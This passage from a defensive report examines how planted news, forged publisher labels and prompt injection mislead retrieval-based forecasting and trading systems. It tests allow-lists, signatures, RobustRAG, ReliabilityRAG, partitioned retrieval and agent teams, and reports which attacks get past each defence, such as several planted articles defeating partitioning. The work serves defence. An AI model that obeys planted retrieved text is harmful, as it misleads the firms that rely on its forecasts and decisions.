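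His critics have offered some weak replies. Meyers says that CrowdStrike has caught poisoning in the wild, but his example is prompt injection rather than false evidence: a malicious script with a hidden message telling any AI system to overlook it. CSO Online's *The democratization of AI data poisoning and how to protect your organization* (2026) argues that poisoning no longer takes expertise or privileged access, because about 250 documents are enough. In the experiment behind that number, the documents only made models produce gibberish.

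Accidental pollution, such as an outdated manual, and deliberate poisoning need different controls, regardless of which is more common, because attackers adapt to controls. Attackers also place errors where they will change a decision, whereas accidental errors are scattered across a firm's data. Sudhakar (2024), in *Subverting AI's Intellect*, writes that attackers try to alter as few data points as possible for the greatest effect. He infers that the altered points will stand out and recommends removing outliers. Removing outliers works well for a misplaced decimal point, but not for stealthy points like those that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed.

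Some measures that improve carelessly collected data also help an attacker. Lu and Zhang's stricter relevance filter did so, yet a firm that judged it by ordinary accuracy would have kept it.

Lee is probably right about an assistant that answers staff questions from the firm's own files, the setting his examples come from. But a system that tracks competitors' prices or forecasts from the news takes most of its evidence from outside, so tidying the shared folders won't protect it. Outside data can also end up in internal files. Sudhakar notes that a careless user can bring in malicious data from public sources. If an analyst saves a planted market report to a shared folder, it becomes an internal document with nothing to mark it as suspect. Neither side has measured losses from both causes in the same firms, so the claim that pollution does more damage overall remains a judgement from experience.

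### What official documents require

Most official documents on the subject are advice. The table covers the main ones for a firm that buys or scrapes data.

| Document | Who must follow it | Evidence it calls for | Does it cover web content read at the time of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI data security from American and allied agencies, May 2025 | Nobody | Records of where data came from, hashes and digital signatures, all voluntary | Yes in principle, but its detailed advice on web data concerns training |
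| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, 2025 edition | Nobody | None | Yes, as "resource control" |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the rules | Not by name |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Most financial firms in the EU | A register of technology contracts, with terms on the authenticity and integrity of data | Probably a paid data service, but not a page on the open web |
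| Model risk principles of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority | Banks that use their own models to calculate required capital | A list of models, records of their data, and independent validation | Not by name, but checks on a model's inputs would include it |

The 2025 guidance addresses the problem most directly. It recommends that firms use reliable sources, track provenance and keep checking data after a system goes live. It also advises buyers of trained models to seek assurances about the data behind them. NIST's taxonomy defines common terms for firms and vendors and describes known defences and their limits. A customer could make either document binding by writing it into a contract.

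Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate training data, and to inputs designed to make a model err. A planted web page could count as such an input, though the article doesn't mention retrieval. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, judging individuals' credit and pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't include systems for tracking competitors, forecasting demand or trading shares, so most of the systems in the experiments described earlier would fall outside Article 15.

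A company that uses a high-risk system it did not build has a narrower duty under a separate article. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Planted articles can easily meet the relevance requirement, because attackers write them to be relevant. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here, so a firm should check which date applies to it.

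Financial firms face stricter rules, but these focus on suppliers and models. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank's contract with a technology supplier to cover data integrity, mainly protection from loss and tampering. A vendor that stored and delivered a false price unchanged would meet that requirement. The British principles, in effect since May 2024, come closer to requiring a check on data quality, because someone independent of the model's developers has to examine the data. However, they apply to banks, and a retailer that sets prices from scraped data has no comparable duty.

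Voluntary guidance may also fail to reach the businesses that need it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the 2025 guidance, but only 1% of businesses in the DSIT survey named the centre as a source of advice, while 27% named outside consultants or IT providers. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices in place to manage its cyber security risks.

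## Tests of checks on a source's identity and history

Under official guidance, firms should use reliable sources and track provenance. The weakest check is to read the publisher's name attached to an article, because a forger can write any name there. Stronger checks rely on the address the firm's crawler contacted, a contract with a supplier, or a digital signature. All of these checks concern who published an item and whether it has changed, so none can show that it is true.

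### Publisher labels and reputation scores

Lu and Zhang tested the same planted articles under three kinds of publisher label. Five articles raised the average forecast by 21.5 percentage points when labelled as coming from major wire services, 21.2 points from obscure websites, and 21.4 points from the outlets that appeared most often in the study's archive. The publisher never factored into the models' written reasoning.

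A reputation score rates a publisher's reliability, so its usefulness for judging an article depends on how well the firm can identify who published it. If an attacker can label an article "Reuters", the article gets Reuters's score.

The label test seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's trading experiment, in which a false report no longer worked once its named source was removed. One possible reason is that the label test changed the source, while the trading experiment removed it. Another is that Lu and Zhang's system summarises each article before forecasting, and the summary may omit the publisher, whereas the trading agent read the report directly.

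Another possible explanation for both results is that models respond to text that reads like sourced news without checking whether the source is real, but the trading test was too small to settle this. Which explanation is right matters little to a defender, because the attacker writes both the label and the article and can supply whichever cue works.

### Allow-lists

An allow-list names the only sources a system may read. Lu and Zhang tested one that kept the 2,000 publishers, out of about 10,600, with the most articles in their archive. The table shows how five planted articles arguing for "yes" affected the standard Qwen forecaster.

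| Test | Average change in forecast | Forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No allow-list | +21.5 points | 74% |
| Allow-list, articles from unknown publishers | −0.4 points | 14% |
| Allow-list, articles with forged labels | +21.3 points | 77% |

The 14% is about what chance would produce, so the list stopped the attack completely until the attacker put an approved publisher's name on the articles.

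The allow-list failed because it identified publishers by a label that the attacker controlled. A source rule has to use information that the attacker can't write, and ordinary software has to apply it before the model receives anything. Telling the model to trust only reputable outlets would not work, because the model receives only the article and its label.

The allow-list did not reduce accuracy. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.248 with the list and 0.250 without it. However, this is weak evidence that a firm can safely drop four-fifths of its publishers. The same forecaster scored 0.159 with no news at all, so the news was making its forecasts worse, and removing some of it was unlikely to do harm. A system that relies on news, like the AIA Forecaster, might lose much more accuracy. Zhang and Stadie did not test an allow-list on their rebuilt version.

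Lu and Zhang chose publishers by the number of articles, which is a poor measure of reliability. This method could include a content farm that publishes hundreds of machine-written articles a day and exclude a careful monthly trade journal.

### Verified domains and licensed feeds

A firm can fill in the publisher's name itself, using the website's domain instead of the name on the page. When the firm's crawler opens an encrypted connection, the site presents a certificate showing that it controls the domain. To pass this check, a forger would have to break into the publisher's site or take over its domain. A licensed feed offers similar assurance, because the supplier delivers articles through an account that the firm can authenticate, under a contract that assigns responsibility. Lu and Zhang recommend verified domains or signed feeds for this reason, but they tested neither.

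These checks prove which organisation delivered an item, but not who wrote it. A planted Reddit comment, for example, still comes from Reddit's domain. Domains also change hands, as Carlini and colleagues showed with the expired addresses in image collections, so a firm needs to review its list when a registration lapses.

Paid press-release wires are a larger gap. Zhang and Stadie point out that an allow-list would admit them and the attacker in their study could publish through them. The fake Walmart release came from GlobeNewswire's real service, so a domain check would have approved it. Newspapers that automatically republish releases create the same problem, because the crawler records the newspaper's domain.

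Excluding the wires would close this gap but also remove many genuine company announcements. A firm could instead record separately who delivered a release and which company it quotes. Software could then hold back a release attributed to Walmart until the same announcement appears on Walmart's own domain. This would delay the news by a few minutes if the company publishes in both places, and longer if it doesn't.

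### Blocking user-generated content

A blocklist, the reverse of an allow-list, admits every source except those it names. Zhang and colleagues tested one on the research agent Co-STORM by removing eight platforms from its search results: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. This necessarily stops their attack, so the test measured what the agent's reports lost without those platforms across 176 questions.

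| Average per question | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (0 to 1) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM ran no extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so it worked from fewer sources. The paper's abstract says blocking degrades the reports, but a fall of 0.04 on a five-point scale is tiny.

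The quality score may not capture the full loss. A language model graded the reports on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and Zhang and colleagues say that such grades mostly reflect how well the agent's own model writes. A fluent report on what customers dislike about a vacuum cleaner could score well without including any customer complaints. Zhang and colleagues did not test blocking on OmniThink, where the loss may be larger because it retrieves only about six pages per question and takes a higher share of them from these platforms.

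A blocklist also misses public forums left off it and ordinary sites that an attacker has hacked or built. In Bi and colleagues' experiment, the planted pages that most often misled the agents imitated official sites and test reports, and a list of eight platforms would not block them.

An agent that looks up a competitor's published prices or regulatory filings loses little if it excludes Reddit and similar platforms. For research on customer opinion, it makes more sense to keep them and label the findings as unverified.

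### What a firm loses with small and new sources

Any list based on size or past record excludes small and new sources. A local newspaper may be the first to report a fire at a supplier's factory, and an engineer's new blog may describe a product fault before the manufacturer admits it. These reports are valuable because few other sources have them, but they are hard to tell from a planted article, which few other sources have either.

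Nobody seems to have measured how much later a system learns of events when it relies only on listed publishers. Lu and Zhang's accuracy figures are averages over 500 questions and don't measure how early the system learned of an event. A better test would take real disruptions, find the first article about each, and count how many of those articles came from publishers outside the list. It would also measure how much later the listed publishers reported the same events.

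Firms can use a source without fully trusting it. Zhang and Stadie suggest weighting passages by their provenance or by how long they have been in the index, though they haven't tested this. A simpler option is to keep unlisted sources out of the automatic forecast and send their reports to an analyst. This preserves the early signal only if the analyst has time to read the reports.

### How a signature works

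A digital signature lets a firm check an article's publisher even when the article has passed through other websites. The publisher holds a private key, a secret number, and gives everyone a matching public key. It computes a hash of the article and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the article)

The firm computes the hash again from the copy it received and checks it:

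result = Verify(public key, hash of the copy received, signature)

The check fails if even one character has changed, because the hash no longer matches, or if somebody without the private key made the signature. The firm still has to know whose public key it is using, so a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, issues a certificate linking the key to a name.

The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its specification, signing software writes a set of statements about the item, such as how it was made and edited, including one that contains the content's hash. The software then lists these statements in a "claim" and signs it. The whole package, called a manifest, can be embedded in the file or stored in an online database.

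The signature on the claim identifies the software that made the claim, though it is easy to mistake for the publisher's. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for news organisations, recommends that publishers add a second signature with their own certificate. Without it, a firm knows that approved software signed the article but not which newsroom published it. The certificate costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a year, and IPTC expects most of the expense to come from integrating the signing system with a newsroom's existing software.

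### What a valid signature proves

A publisher's valid signature proves who published the item and that nobody has altered the signed content since, but not that the item is true. IPTC checks that organisations are genuine news publishers before adding them to its list of verified publishers, but its *Media Provenance* explains that IPTC vouches only for their identity.

The people who hacked AP's Twitter account presumably did not have a signing key, so a trading system that required AP's signature would have ignored the false tweet. But a press-release wire that signed everything it published would have signed a fake release too. A signature also can't protect against an insider with normal access to the publisher's system.

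A C2PA signature covers only what the software included in the hash. The standard allows the software to leave out some of a file's metadata, such as an unverified user name. A firm that relies on an author or a date should therefore check that the signature covers that field.

The manifest may not contain the item's full history either. IPTC recommends that, for now, publishers delete all earlier provenance data before publication and add only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects sources and staff, because the earlier data can include a photographer's location. The firm can therefore see who vouches for the item, but not everything that happened to it before publication.

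An outside service can add a trusted time-stamp, which C2PA describes as "proof of existence" at a given time. This would prevent someone from writing an article today and dating it last month. The time-stamp can't show when a false claim first became public, since an attacker could time-stamp an article and publish it weeks later.

### Signing text

Most early uses of C2PA involved images. Version 2.3 of the standard, from December 2025, added support for plain text files. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 defines three methods:

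- plain text carries the manifest in invisible characters
- structured text, such as source code, carries it in a comment or at the top of the file
- web pages carry it in the page's code, or link to it

The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, so a signed paragraph can keep its manifest on another site. According to the documentation for the software library *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the standard allows this method only where no other is feasible.

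A typical system for collecting news could destroy all three. Programs that extract the readable text from a web page discard its code and comments. A firm that strips invisible characters to guard against hidden text would strip the manifest with them. Splitting an article into passages also breaks the match, because the hash covers the signed text as a whole. The signature can no longer be checked by the time the language model reads a passage, so the firm has to check it when it first collects the page, store the result, and attach that result to every passage from the article.

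### How many publishers sign

Very few publishers sign even their images. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that only 15 of the 6,845 images it had analysed by 1 July 2026 (0.22%) carried a manifest. OpenAI, Adobe and Canva signed 11 of these, and IPTC signed the other four. This count does not yet include the separate publisher signature, so it may have missed some that newsrooms added.

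There seems to be no public count of signed text. IPTC's list of verified publishers, which gives some idea of the scale, includes the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Agence France-Presse and two German broadcasters, with France Télévisions, NTB and RTÉ added later. These publishers don't necessarily sign their articles. France Télévisions, for example, signs the video of its daily news broadcast.

So few articles are signed that a firm can't reject every unsigned one. An attacker can therefore leave the signature off, and the planted article will look like almost all genuine news. IPTC hopes that a missing signature will eventually be a warning sign. For now, a firm can treat it as one only when the supplier has promised to sign everything it sends.

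A check can fail for reasons other than manipulation. Two of the 15 images failed, one because its certificate had expired and the other because the file had changed after signing. IPTC says such changes usually happen when a delivery network compresses images. Websites also remove manifests. LinkedIn displays an icon on signed images but strips the data readers need to check them.

### Dated copies

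A stored hash protects only the firm's own copy of a page. To detect changes to the page itself, the crawler must fetch it again and compare the new version with the old one. This needs no help from the publisher, and it would reveal text added to an established page, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack on Reddit threads.

The comparison shows the firm how old each sentence is, but, as with training data, it can't tell a planted edit from an honest one. The firm can use a sentence's age to delay trusting new text. Carlini and colleagues' figures for Wikipedia suggest that waiting one day would avoid about 90% of bad edits. That delay is acceptable when a firm wants background on a competitor, but not when it is tracking today's prices.

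Comparing copies cannot detect an article that was false from the start, including all the wholly invented articles in the forecasting experiments, because every copy contains the same falsehood. Nobody appears to have measured how many planted edits a firm would catch in practice by comparing copies.

Copies in a public web archive are stronger evidence than the firm's own in a dispute with a data vendor or in court, because the firm could not have altered them. A trusted time-stamp on the firm's own hash would serve much the same purpose, though. An archive's crawler also visits from a different network, so it may receive a different version of a page from the one the firm saw. Comparing the two versions could expose a shop that shows false prices to a competitor's crawler, unless the shop recognises the archive's crawler too.

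### Checking a data vendor

A firm that buys finished tables can use these checks only if the vendor keeps the evidence. The buyer can ask for each record's web address and collection time, a hash, and a saved copy of the page. If the vendor supplies only a product, a seller and a price, the buyer cannot trace a suspicious figure. There seem to be no public figures on how many buyers compare purchased records with the original pages.

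Such comparisons find careless errors much more easily than targeted ones. If a share *q* of the records is false and the buyer checks *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. But if an attacker falsifies one price in a table of 10,000, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. A buyer worried about manipulation should therefore mostly check the records that affect its largest decisions, such as the prices of its best-selling products.

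The buyer also needs to look at the page as a customer would, from an ordinary device and network, at about the time the vendor collected it. If the buyer uses the vendor's crawler or saved copy, it will see the same false price the vendor saw.

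## Tests of cross-checking and combining separate answers

A verified domain or signature shows who published a report. To check whether the report is true, a firm usually looks for a second source, and an AI system that reads several articles before answering does something similar. How much a second source adds depends on where it got its information.

### When a second report adds evidence

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier's factory has closed, and that a news site is four times as likely to report the closure if it happened as if it didn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four:

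odds after the reports = odds before × 4 × 4 × ...

Suppose the odds that a story is true start at 1 to 9. One report raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Two independent reports raise the probability to 64%, and three raise it to 88%. A site that republishes everything from the first source adds no evidence, because it would have carried the story whether or not it was true. With one original and two copies, the probability is still 31%, but a system that counts them as three independent reports puts it at 88%.

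The news reports that repeated the fake Walmart release in 2021 were copies in this sense. Copies don't have to look alike, because two journalists who each write their own article from the same press release will share its errors. An attacker can also fake independent sources by publishing several articles that seem to come from different people.

Competitors' prices are hard to cross-check because they usually have a single origin. If ten comparison sites all took a price from the competitor's own page, the firm has only one source. A receipt from a real purchase would be a second one.

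### Estimating reliability and truth together

Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models, under the names "data fusion" and "truth discovery". *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about everybody. Another is wrong about three of the five, and two more copy from it, so a majority vote gets three employers wrong.

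Judging sources by how often they agree with the vote also fails. In this example, the majority agrees with the bad source every time, so that source seems perfect, while the only fully correct source seems wrong about three people.

Dong and colleagues' method gives accurate sources more weight. If a source is right with probability A, and each question has n possible wrong answers, its weight is:

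weight = n × A ÷ (1 − A)

An answer's score is the product of the weights of the sources that give it, or 1 if no source gives it. The probability that an answer is true is its score divided by the total score of all possible answers. Three sources with accuracies of 97%, 60% and 40% name different employers for one researcher. With five possible wrong answers, the sources' weights are about 162, 7.5 and 3.3, and the three answers that no source gives add 3 to the total. The first source's answer therefore has a probability of 162 ÷ (162 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 3), or 92%. The least accurate source's answer has a probability of 2%, but this rises to 18% if the calculation counts two copies of that source as independent sources.

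The method detects copying from shared mistakes. For example, two sources might each be right 90% of the time, with ten possible wrong answers to each question. If they work independently, they will give the same wrong answer to only 0.1% of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, this rises to about 8%. Shared correct answers provide almost no evidence of copying, because copying raises their frequency only from 81% to 88%.

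This looks circular, because finding the copies requires knowing which answers are wrong, and that depends on finding the copies. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) describes the usual solution, which starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate. The program then estimates which sources copy from which, how likely each answer is to be true and how accurate each source is, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

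Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, tested such methods on data collected in 2011 from 55 stock websites and 38 flight websites. They had expected the data to be fairly clean, but the websites disagreed on 70% of the facts. About half of the disagreements came from ambiguity, such as different definitions of the same figure. Another 20% came from old data, and 30% seemed to be mistakes. The correct value appeared on more than half of the websites for only 70% of the facts. The methods found the correct value for 96% of facts on average, but no single method was consistently best, and wrong estimates of which websites were reliable or copied from others could make the results worse. For stocks, the "correct" values came from a vote among five well-known financial sites, so the test would have missed an error common to those sites.

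None of the errors in that study was known to be deliberate. An attacker could run a website that reports thousands of prices accurately and falsifies one. The method would rate the site as highly reliable, and if other sites copied it, there would be almost no shared mistakes to reveal the copying. The method would also struggle with planted news, since a new site with one article has no record to judge. Truth discovery therefore seems better suited to finding careless vendors in a large table of prices than to checking a report that a factory has closed.

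A program can detect copying between news sites. *SLiMFast* (2015) describes a test on online news portals in which accounting for copying improved accuracy when the researchers had very few verified answers to learn from. The portals that appeared to copy each other often covered the same region or the same kind of news. A firm could group sites that appear to copy each other and count each group once, but nobody seems to have tested this against planted articles.

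### Separate answers from separate evidence

Another approach makes no attempt to work out which source is lying. It limits how many answers any one source can influence.

The idea of combining separate answers comes from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RobustRAG, a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved text. Normally the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG divides the passages into small groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers.

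Written answers are harder to combine than votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer using only these keywords. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word in one planted passage.

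On one set of questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. Xiang and colleagues could also prove that RobustRAG's answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct no matter what a limited number of planted passages contained. The undefended system had no such guarantee. They mostly studied one planted passage among ten.

Forecasts are easier to combine because they are numbers. Zhang and Stadie adapted the idea by splitting the whole archive, where RobustRAG splits only the passages that a search has already returned. Their version of partitioned retrieval works as follows:

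1. Software assigns every passage in the archive to one of eight parts, using a hash of the passage's identifier.
2. The system runs eight times, and each run can search only its own part.
3. Each run makes a forecast without seeing the others.
4. The system reports the median of the eight forecasts.

### What the median can guarantee

Suppose the eight runs forecast these percentage returns for a share: −1.2, −0.9, −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The mean is −0.475%, and the median, which is the average of the two middle values, is −0.55%. Then an attacker who wants the firm to buy the share plants articles that change some of the lowest forecasts to +3%.

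| Forecasts changed to +3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.475 | −0.55 |
| The lowest one | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| The lowest two | +0.54 | −0.10 |
| The lowest three | +1.01 | +0.25 |
| The lowest four | +1.46 | +1.70 |

Changing one forecast makes the mean positive but barely moves the median. With three changed, the median stays within the range of the original forecasts but turns positive, so a firm that trades on the forecast's direction would buy. With four changed, the median jumps to 1.70, far above all the original forecasts and above the mean.

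If planted content affects fewer than half of the forecasts, the median is guaranteed to stay between the lowest and highest unaffected forecasts. This holds whatever the planted articles contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. However, the predicted direction can still change, as the third changed forecast shows, and the unaffected forecasts may themselves be inaccurate.

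A firm can calculate how safe the direction of a particular forecast is. With eight forecasts in order from lowest to highest, an attacker who controls *b* of them (up to three) can raise the median at most to:

highest possible median = average of forecasts number 4 + *b* and 5 + *b*

In the example, this gives −0.10 for two and +0.25 for three, so the attacker must reach three parts to change the direction. If all eight forecasts had been clearly negative, the attacker would have needed four. RobustRAG has a similar rule for multiple-choice questions, where an answer is safe if it leads the runner-up among the clean passages by more than the number of planted passages.

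Both rules depend on clean evidence outnumbering planted evidence. Xiang and colleagues point out that when useful genuine passages are in the minority, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. A question about a little-known supplier may have only one useful genuine passage, or none.

### A version for web search

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to systems that search the web. The language model first answers the question separately from each of the top ten pages, and the system drops pages that don't contain an answer. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model writes the final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the system uses the one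 with the higher-ranked pages.

The defence barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. With GPT-4o-mini on one set of questions, the defended system answered 76% correctly, compared with 77% for an undefended system and 71% for RobustRAG. When a prompt injection replaced the top-ranked page, the defended system scored 70%, the undefended one 49% and RobustRAG 68%. The advantage over RobustRAG was larger for long answers. On biography writing, graded out of 100, the defended system scored 80 without an attack and RobustRAG scored 61. The researchers found a similar pattern when the attacker planted false statements instead of instructions.

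The mathematical guarantee covers attacks on at most a fifth of the pages and requires the second model to make few mistakes. It becomes strong only as the number of pages grows. If the second model made no mistakes, the method would work whenever fewer than half of the pages were planted.

The RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG papers share three authors but differ on whether to trust search rankings. ReliabilityRAG, the later paper, treats a high rank as a sign of reliability because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation of their results. RobustRAG does not rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it too. For product research, RobustRAG's assumption seems safer, since user-generated pages made up more than half of the top results in the Chinese product searches described earlier.

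The bigger problem for business use is that the test questions had answers on several pages. If a firm asks whether a supplier has lost its licence, and the only page that mentions the licence is planted, the system will drop the other nine pages for not containing an answer. That leaves the planted page as the largest consistent set. Conversely, the system may reject a correct new report because it contradicts nine older pages that are now out of date.

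### How partitioned retrieval did on forecasts

In Zhang and Stadie's main result, partitioned retrieval cut the reversal rate on shares from 82% to 14%. All eight runs read the planted article in the undefended test, but only one did in the defended test. This comparison is the most favourable to the defence. When the systems did their own searching on ForecastBench questions, the rate fell from 22% for a single search to 14%. Re-running the eight-run system without any planted article reversed 9% of forecasts, so the defence removed most of the planted article's effect.

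It did so even though splitting the archive makes a planted article easier to find, because the article competes with only an eighth of the genuine news. On the share questions, the ordinary hybrid search found a single planted article 25% of the time. After the split, slightly more than one of the eight runs found it on average, which suggests that the run with the article in its part usually found it. The article sometimes reached more than one run, probably because the software had cut it into passages and assigned each passage to a part separately. Keeping each article whole would fix this.

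The protection disappeared when the attacker published four articles about the same invented event, each from a different angle. The articles ended up in different partitions and reached about three of the eight runs on average. The reversal rate rose from 15% to 38%, no better than the 33% for the same system without partitions.

On the ForecastBench questions, four reworded copies had a similar effect, raising the rate from 14% to 34%. These copies barely helped the attacker against an ordinary search, but when they are in separate parts, they probably no longer compete with each other. Partitioning therefore defends well against one article but makes extra copies more useful to the attacker.

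A firm could reduce this problem by putting everything from one publisher, or everything about one reported event, into the same part. An attacker would then need several publishers, or articles different enough to pass as reports of separate events. Grouping by publisher works only if the firm can verify who the publisher is. Zhang and Stadie tested neither kind of grouping.

### Adding a filter to each part

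Zhang and Stadie also combined partitioned retrieval with a filter that removes passages a model judges to be fabricated. Changing one fact in a genuine article is more likely to get past the filter than inventing a whole event, so they tested both kinds of planted article. The table shows the reversal rates when the system did its own searching.

| Planted articles | Partitioned retrieval alone | With the filter in each part |
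|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 1 altered genuine article | 12% | 6% |
| 4 altered, reworded | 17% | 7% |
| 8 altered, reworded | 18% | 14% |
| 16 altered, reworded | 26% | 18% |

At four articles, combining the filter with the median brought the rate back to about the 9% that occurs by chance. The two defences have different weaknesses. Invented articles can reach several parts, but the filter removes nearly all of them. An altered article gets through the filter about half the time, but one or two such articles cannot move a median of eight answers.

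Sixteen altered articles overcame both defences. After filtering, 38% of the runs still contained an altered article, and for 38% of the questions, most of the eight runs did. The damage was limited because changing one fact moves a forecast less than inventing an event does. The results for 8 and 16 articles come from only about 40 questions each, so the point at which the defence starts to fail is uncertain. Zhang and Stadie did not test more than 16 articles.

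The combination has serious drawbacks when there are no planted articles. It changed 29% of the system's decisions, compared with 9% for a plain re-run. The proportion of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, and the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages. Each forecast took 48 calls to a language model, 40 of them for the filter. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but these systems were not very accurate at forecasting shares to begin with.

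Part of this drawback comes from the design, not from a fault in the filter. A true exclusive report is also a single article in a single part, so the median discounts it just as it does a false one. Partitioned retrieval alone cut the system's response to genuine fresh news by about a third. A firm that wants to react to news before its competitors do would gain protection but lose some of the responsiveness it most wants from the system.

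### When planted articles hold the majority

Lu and Zhang tested a version closer to the original RobustRAG. Their system searched the whole archive as usual, made one forecast from each article it kept and one with no article, and took the median.

Without an attack, the defense improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because the small models no longer tended to raise the probability with every extra document when they read one document at a time. The defended system was still less accurate than the same model with no news, so this benefit may not carry over to a better forecaster.

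With the defence, one planted article reversed 18% of forecasts, down from 56% without it and not far above the 12% to 13% that changed by chance. Five planted articles reversed 52%, down from 74%. The system typically made about seven forecasts per question, and five of them came from planted articles, so the attacker controlled the median.

Splitting search results gives weaker protection here than splitting the archive before the search. A search for relevant articles favours the planted ones, so they may already be the majority when the system splits the results. If the system splits the archive first, the attacker's five articles must also be spread across enough parts for the attack to work.

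### Teams of agents

Some firms use several AI agents with different roles, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with a single trading agent. The last agent in every arrangement followed the same trading rules.

In the linear arrangement, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the hierarchical arrangement, which Wang and Saxena call a star, three analysts study the company's business, its technical indicators and market sentiment, and an aggregator combines their assessments for the trader. In the peer debate, three analysts form their own views and discuss them for two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion. The table shows the share of trading decisions that planted text changed.

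| Arrangement | All attacks | Invented fact | Several sources that appear to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| Linear | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Hierarchical | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Peer debate | 74% | 100% | 88% |

The debate gave essentially no protection because the three analysts had read the same news. After two rounds they often agreed, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation, although it all stemmed from one planted item. When Wang and Saxena compared each arrangement with its own decisions before the attack, the figure for the debate rose to 84%, while the figure for the hierarchical arrangement stayed at about 10%.

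The analysts in the hierarchical arrangement also shared a news feed, so independent evidence can't explain its success. The planted story appeared in at least one agent's output in every run. But the aggregator compared the story with the other assessments and the real market indicators, then gave the trader a cautious summary that the trader usually didn't act on.

The caution that leads the hierarchical system to ignore a false report of an arrest might also lead it to ignore a true one. Wang and Saxena don't show how it reacts to genuine breaking news. They did check whether the system was simply passive, and found that it traded as often as the single agent when nothing was planted. But both traded only one of the eight stocks, which is too few to rule out passivity. The comparison also used a small model from 2024 and one planted text for each type of attack.

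The AIA Forecaster has the same weakness as the debate, since its ten agents share a search tool. Giving each agent a different news supplier would make their agreement stronger evidence. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing separate feeds but did not test this. Two suppliers that both carry press-release wires could still deliver the same false release.

### When no correct source exists

Cross-checking can work only if there is something correct to check against. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied this with AI agents that look for security flaws in software and consult public articles about known flaws. They added one misleading article to a private copy of a collection of these articles and observed whether the agent relied on it.

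Agents rejected false claims that they could check against the program's code. Newer models were better than older ones at rejecting false claims that only general knowledge could refute. Every model tested accepted claims that it could not check against either the code or its own knowledge. In tests with real software, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about all three well-documented flaws, but accepted seven of eight false claims about flaws that became public after its training.

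Having the agent compare several articles substantially reduced its reliance on the false one when a correct article was also available. Without a correct article, the agent found only more weak evidence when it searched further. Park and colleagues also told agents to separate the claims they could verify from those they couldn't. In five test cases, this cut acceptance of the false claim from 100% to about zero, because the agents could rely on the code instead.

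These were technical tasks, but businesses also find some claims easier to check than others. A firm that received a delivery this morning can easily check a report that its supplier has stopped shipping. The firm's own records of orders, invoices and sales come from outside the web, so an attacker can't change them by publishing articles. The firm may have no such way to check a claim about a private competitor's plans for next year, and it then learns very little from the number of articles that repeat the claim. Park and colleagues recommend treating a conclusion as provisional and passing it to a person if it rests on one unverifiable claim.

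### Who can split the evidence

A firm can use partitioned retrieval if it keeps its own archive of crawled pages or licensed news, because it can choose which part of the archive each run searches. A firm that searches the live web through another company's service can't divide the index, so it can only separate the results the search returns, as ReliabilityRAG does.

Such a firm could give each of its agents a different set of websites to search, as a rough substitute for dividing the index. Zhang and Stadie mention isolating sources in this way but did not test it. It would also reduce the broad searching that makes these systems good forecasters. The two large systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt both search the open web in their original form, so the firms most exposed to planted news can't use the strongest defence in these tests.

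## Tests of content screening, data monitoring and decision limits

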